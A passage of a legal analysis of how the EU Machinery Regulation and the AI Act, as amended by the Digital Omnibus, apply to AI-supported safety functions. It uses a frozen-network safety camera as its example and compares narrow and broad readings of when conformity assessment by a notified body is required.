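The Commission's guide to the Regulation might eventually clarify the matter. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page by the CE-marking software maker IBF Solutions, the expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. None of these chapters is about AI, and the guide's editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions. The finished guide will not be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts in April, member states pointed out that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

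Although the narrow reading fits the Regulation's wording better, the broad one fits its purpose and the Commission's own usage. A manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading to avoid a notified body therefore takes a legal risk.

### The camera under both readings

If the camera's network is frozen, the two readings lead to these results:

| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
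| Camera system sold separately | Part B: notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant | Part A: notified body always |
| Camera system built into a listed metal press by its manufacturer | Part B for the press: notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant, including the camera | Part A for the camera system: notified body always |
| Same system built into an unlisted packaging machine by its manufacturer | manufacturer alone | Part A for the camera system: notified body always |

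For the first two products, the dispute makes little difference at present. No harmonised standard covers learned detection, so the manufacturer needs a notified body on either reading. But once such a standard exists, only the narrow reading would allow the manufacturer to assess the camera without a notified body.

The packaging machine is the more important case. On the narrow reading, its manufacturer needs no outside check to install a network that protects people's hands, even though no harmonised standard covers the network. This is hard to reconcile with how the Regulation treats the same camera when it is sold separately.

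A device certified under the old directive keeps its certificate until it expires. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate for new requirements, such as those on AI safety, without repeating the whole examination.

### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act originally applied to high-risk AI in machinery alongside the machinery rules. To reduce this overlap, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly to machinery, including the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an overview by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

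The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules begin for high-risk AI in the products that remain in Section A. The Act's rules for separately listed high-risk uses, such as certain biometric systems, begin on 2 December 2027.

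From January 2027 until the additions apply, which could take 18 months, a manufacturer of the press camera must meet only the Machinery Regulation's present requirements. During this time, harmonised standards written for the AI Act can also give a presumption of conformity "as regards high-risk AI systems". It is unclear how much this will help, because Annex III does not yet use that term, and the Omnibus cites the late arrival of standards as a reason for postponing the AI Act's rules.

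The dispute over frozen models will still matter after 2028. The AI Act classes a safety component as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, the packaging machine does not require such assessment, so the new requirements would apparently not apply to its frozen network either.
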